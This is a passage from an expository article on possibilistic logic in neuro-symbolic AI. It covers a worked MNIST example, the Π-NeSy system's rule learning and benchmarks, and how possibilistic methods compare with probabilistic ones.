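1. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.995 of being a 0, and the second a probability of 0.98 of being a 1.
2. The program turns these into possibility degrees, using either the cautious conversion or the tightest bounds. The cautious one gives a level of 0.01 to the first digit being a 1 and 0.04 to the second being a 0, and 1 to the alternatives.
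3. Rules such as "if the first digit is 0, the pair is 00 or 01" put a ceiling on each pair. The pair 01 gets 1, 00 gets 0.04, and 10 and 11 get 0.01.
4. A second set of rules gives "different" the level 1 and "same" the level 0.04.

Each set of rules can be written as one matrix, and inference multiplies it by a vector, with the minimum and maximum in place of addition and multiplication. This takes about as much computation as an ordinary matrix product. If the network's output doesn't distinguish between 0 and 1 for one of the images, "same" and "different" both get level 1, and the program draws no conclusion.

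The program can also learn the levels r and s of its rules. It learns them from equations rather than by gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, which does not directly apply because the minimum and maximum are not differentiable everywhere. Each training example gives a set of equations whose unknowns are the levels. If the equations have no solution, the program works out how far the target levels would have to move for a solution to exist. This distance is 0.04 in the example above, and 1 for an example in which the network has misread a digit. The program discards examples whose distance exceeds a chosen threshold. From the rest, it correctly learns that the rules about pairs of digits are completely certain.

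Baaj and Marquis tested the system on two families of problems built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One is to add two numbers of up to 100 digits each, and the other is to check whether a completed sudoku of 16 or 81 images is valid. They report that the results show the system to be effective in comparison with the leading neuro-symbolic methods. The network alone read 99.52% of test digits correctly, averaged over ten trainings, which gives a yardstick for the addition problems. If its errors are independent, the chance of reading every digit in a sum correctly is:

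| Digits in each number | Images to read | Chance that all are correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 99% |
| 4 | 8 | 96% |
| 15 | 30 | 87% |
| 100 | 200 | 38% |

The rules of arithmetic add no information about which digits the images show, so no calculus can do much better than this with the same network. The benchmark is therefore a poor test of how a system represents ignorance, though it is a good test of whether the system can compute with long numbers. It also doesn't need the possibilistic treatment of uncertain rules, because the rules of addition and sudoku are certain. The method isn't purely ordinal, since it starts from numerical probabilities and measures distances between levels when it learns.

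### What the uses have in common

In nearly all these uses, the input is a list of statements, some of which take priority over others and some of which contradict each other, and the user needs a conclusion more than a probability. A ranking is enough to decide which statement to accept when they conflict. It also reduces the reasoning to a few ordinary logical queries or a product of matrices, whereas exact probabilistic reasoning is often intractable.

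Li (2025), in *Possibilistic Computation Tree Logic over Finitely-Valued Kripke Structures*, studied a logic for specifying how a system with uncertain behaviour should develop over time. If transitions between states have only finitely many possibility levels, a program can always decide, in at most exponential time, whether some system satisfies a given specification. No program can do this in general for the full probabilistic counterpart of the logic. However, the possibilistic logic is useful only for questions about possibility, so an engineer who must guarantee a failure rate below one in a million still needs the probabilistic one.

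Direct comparisons with probabilistic methods are rare. Π-NeSy competes on a benchmark from the probabilistic literature, and the theories learned from Markov models are judged against a probabilistic model. The football and poker experiments compared the method only with ordinary classifiers, and the tests of learned logic programs left out the levels. Comparisons are rare partly because a fair test needs many cases with known answers, and someone who has those can usually estimate probabilities from them.

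For the same reason, probability remains the usual choice in machine learning and in diagnosis from large collections of records. Data supply the frequencies, probability lets many weak signs add up to strong evidence, and its smooth functions suit gradient descent. Kuželka and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that the qualitative character of possibilistic logic makes learning difficult, and that existing methods for learning possibilistic theories had had limited impact on applications.
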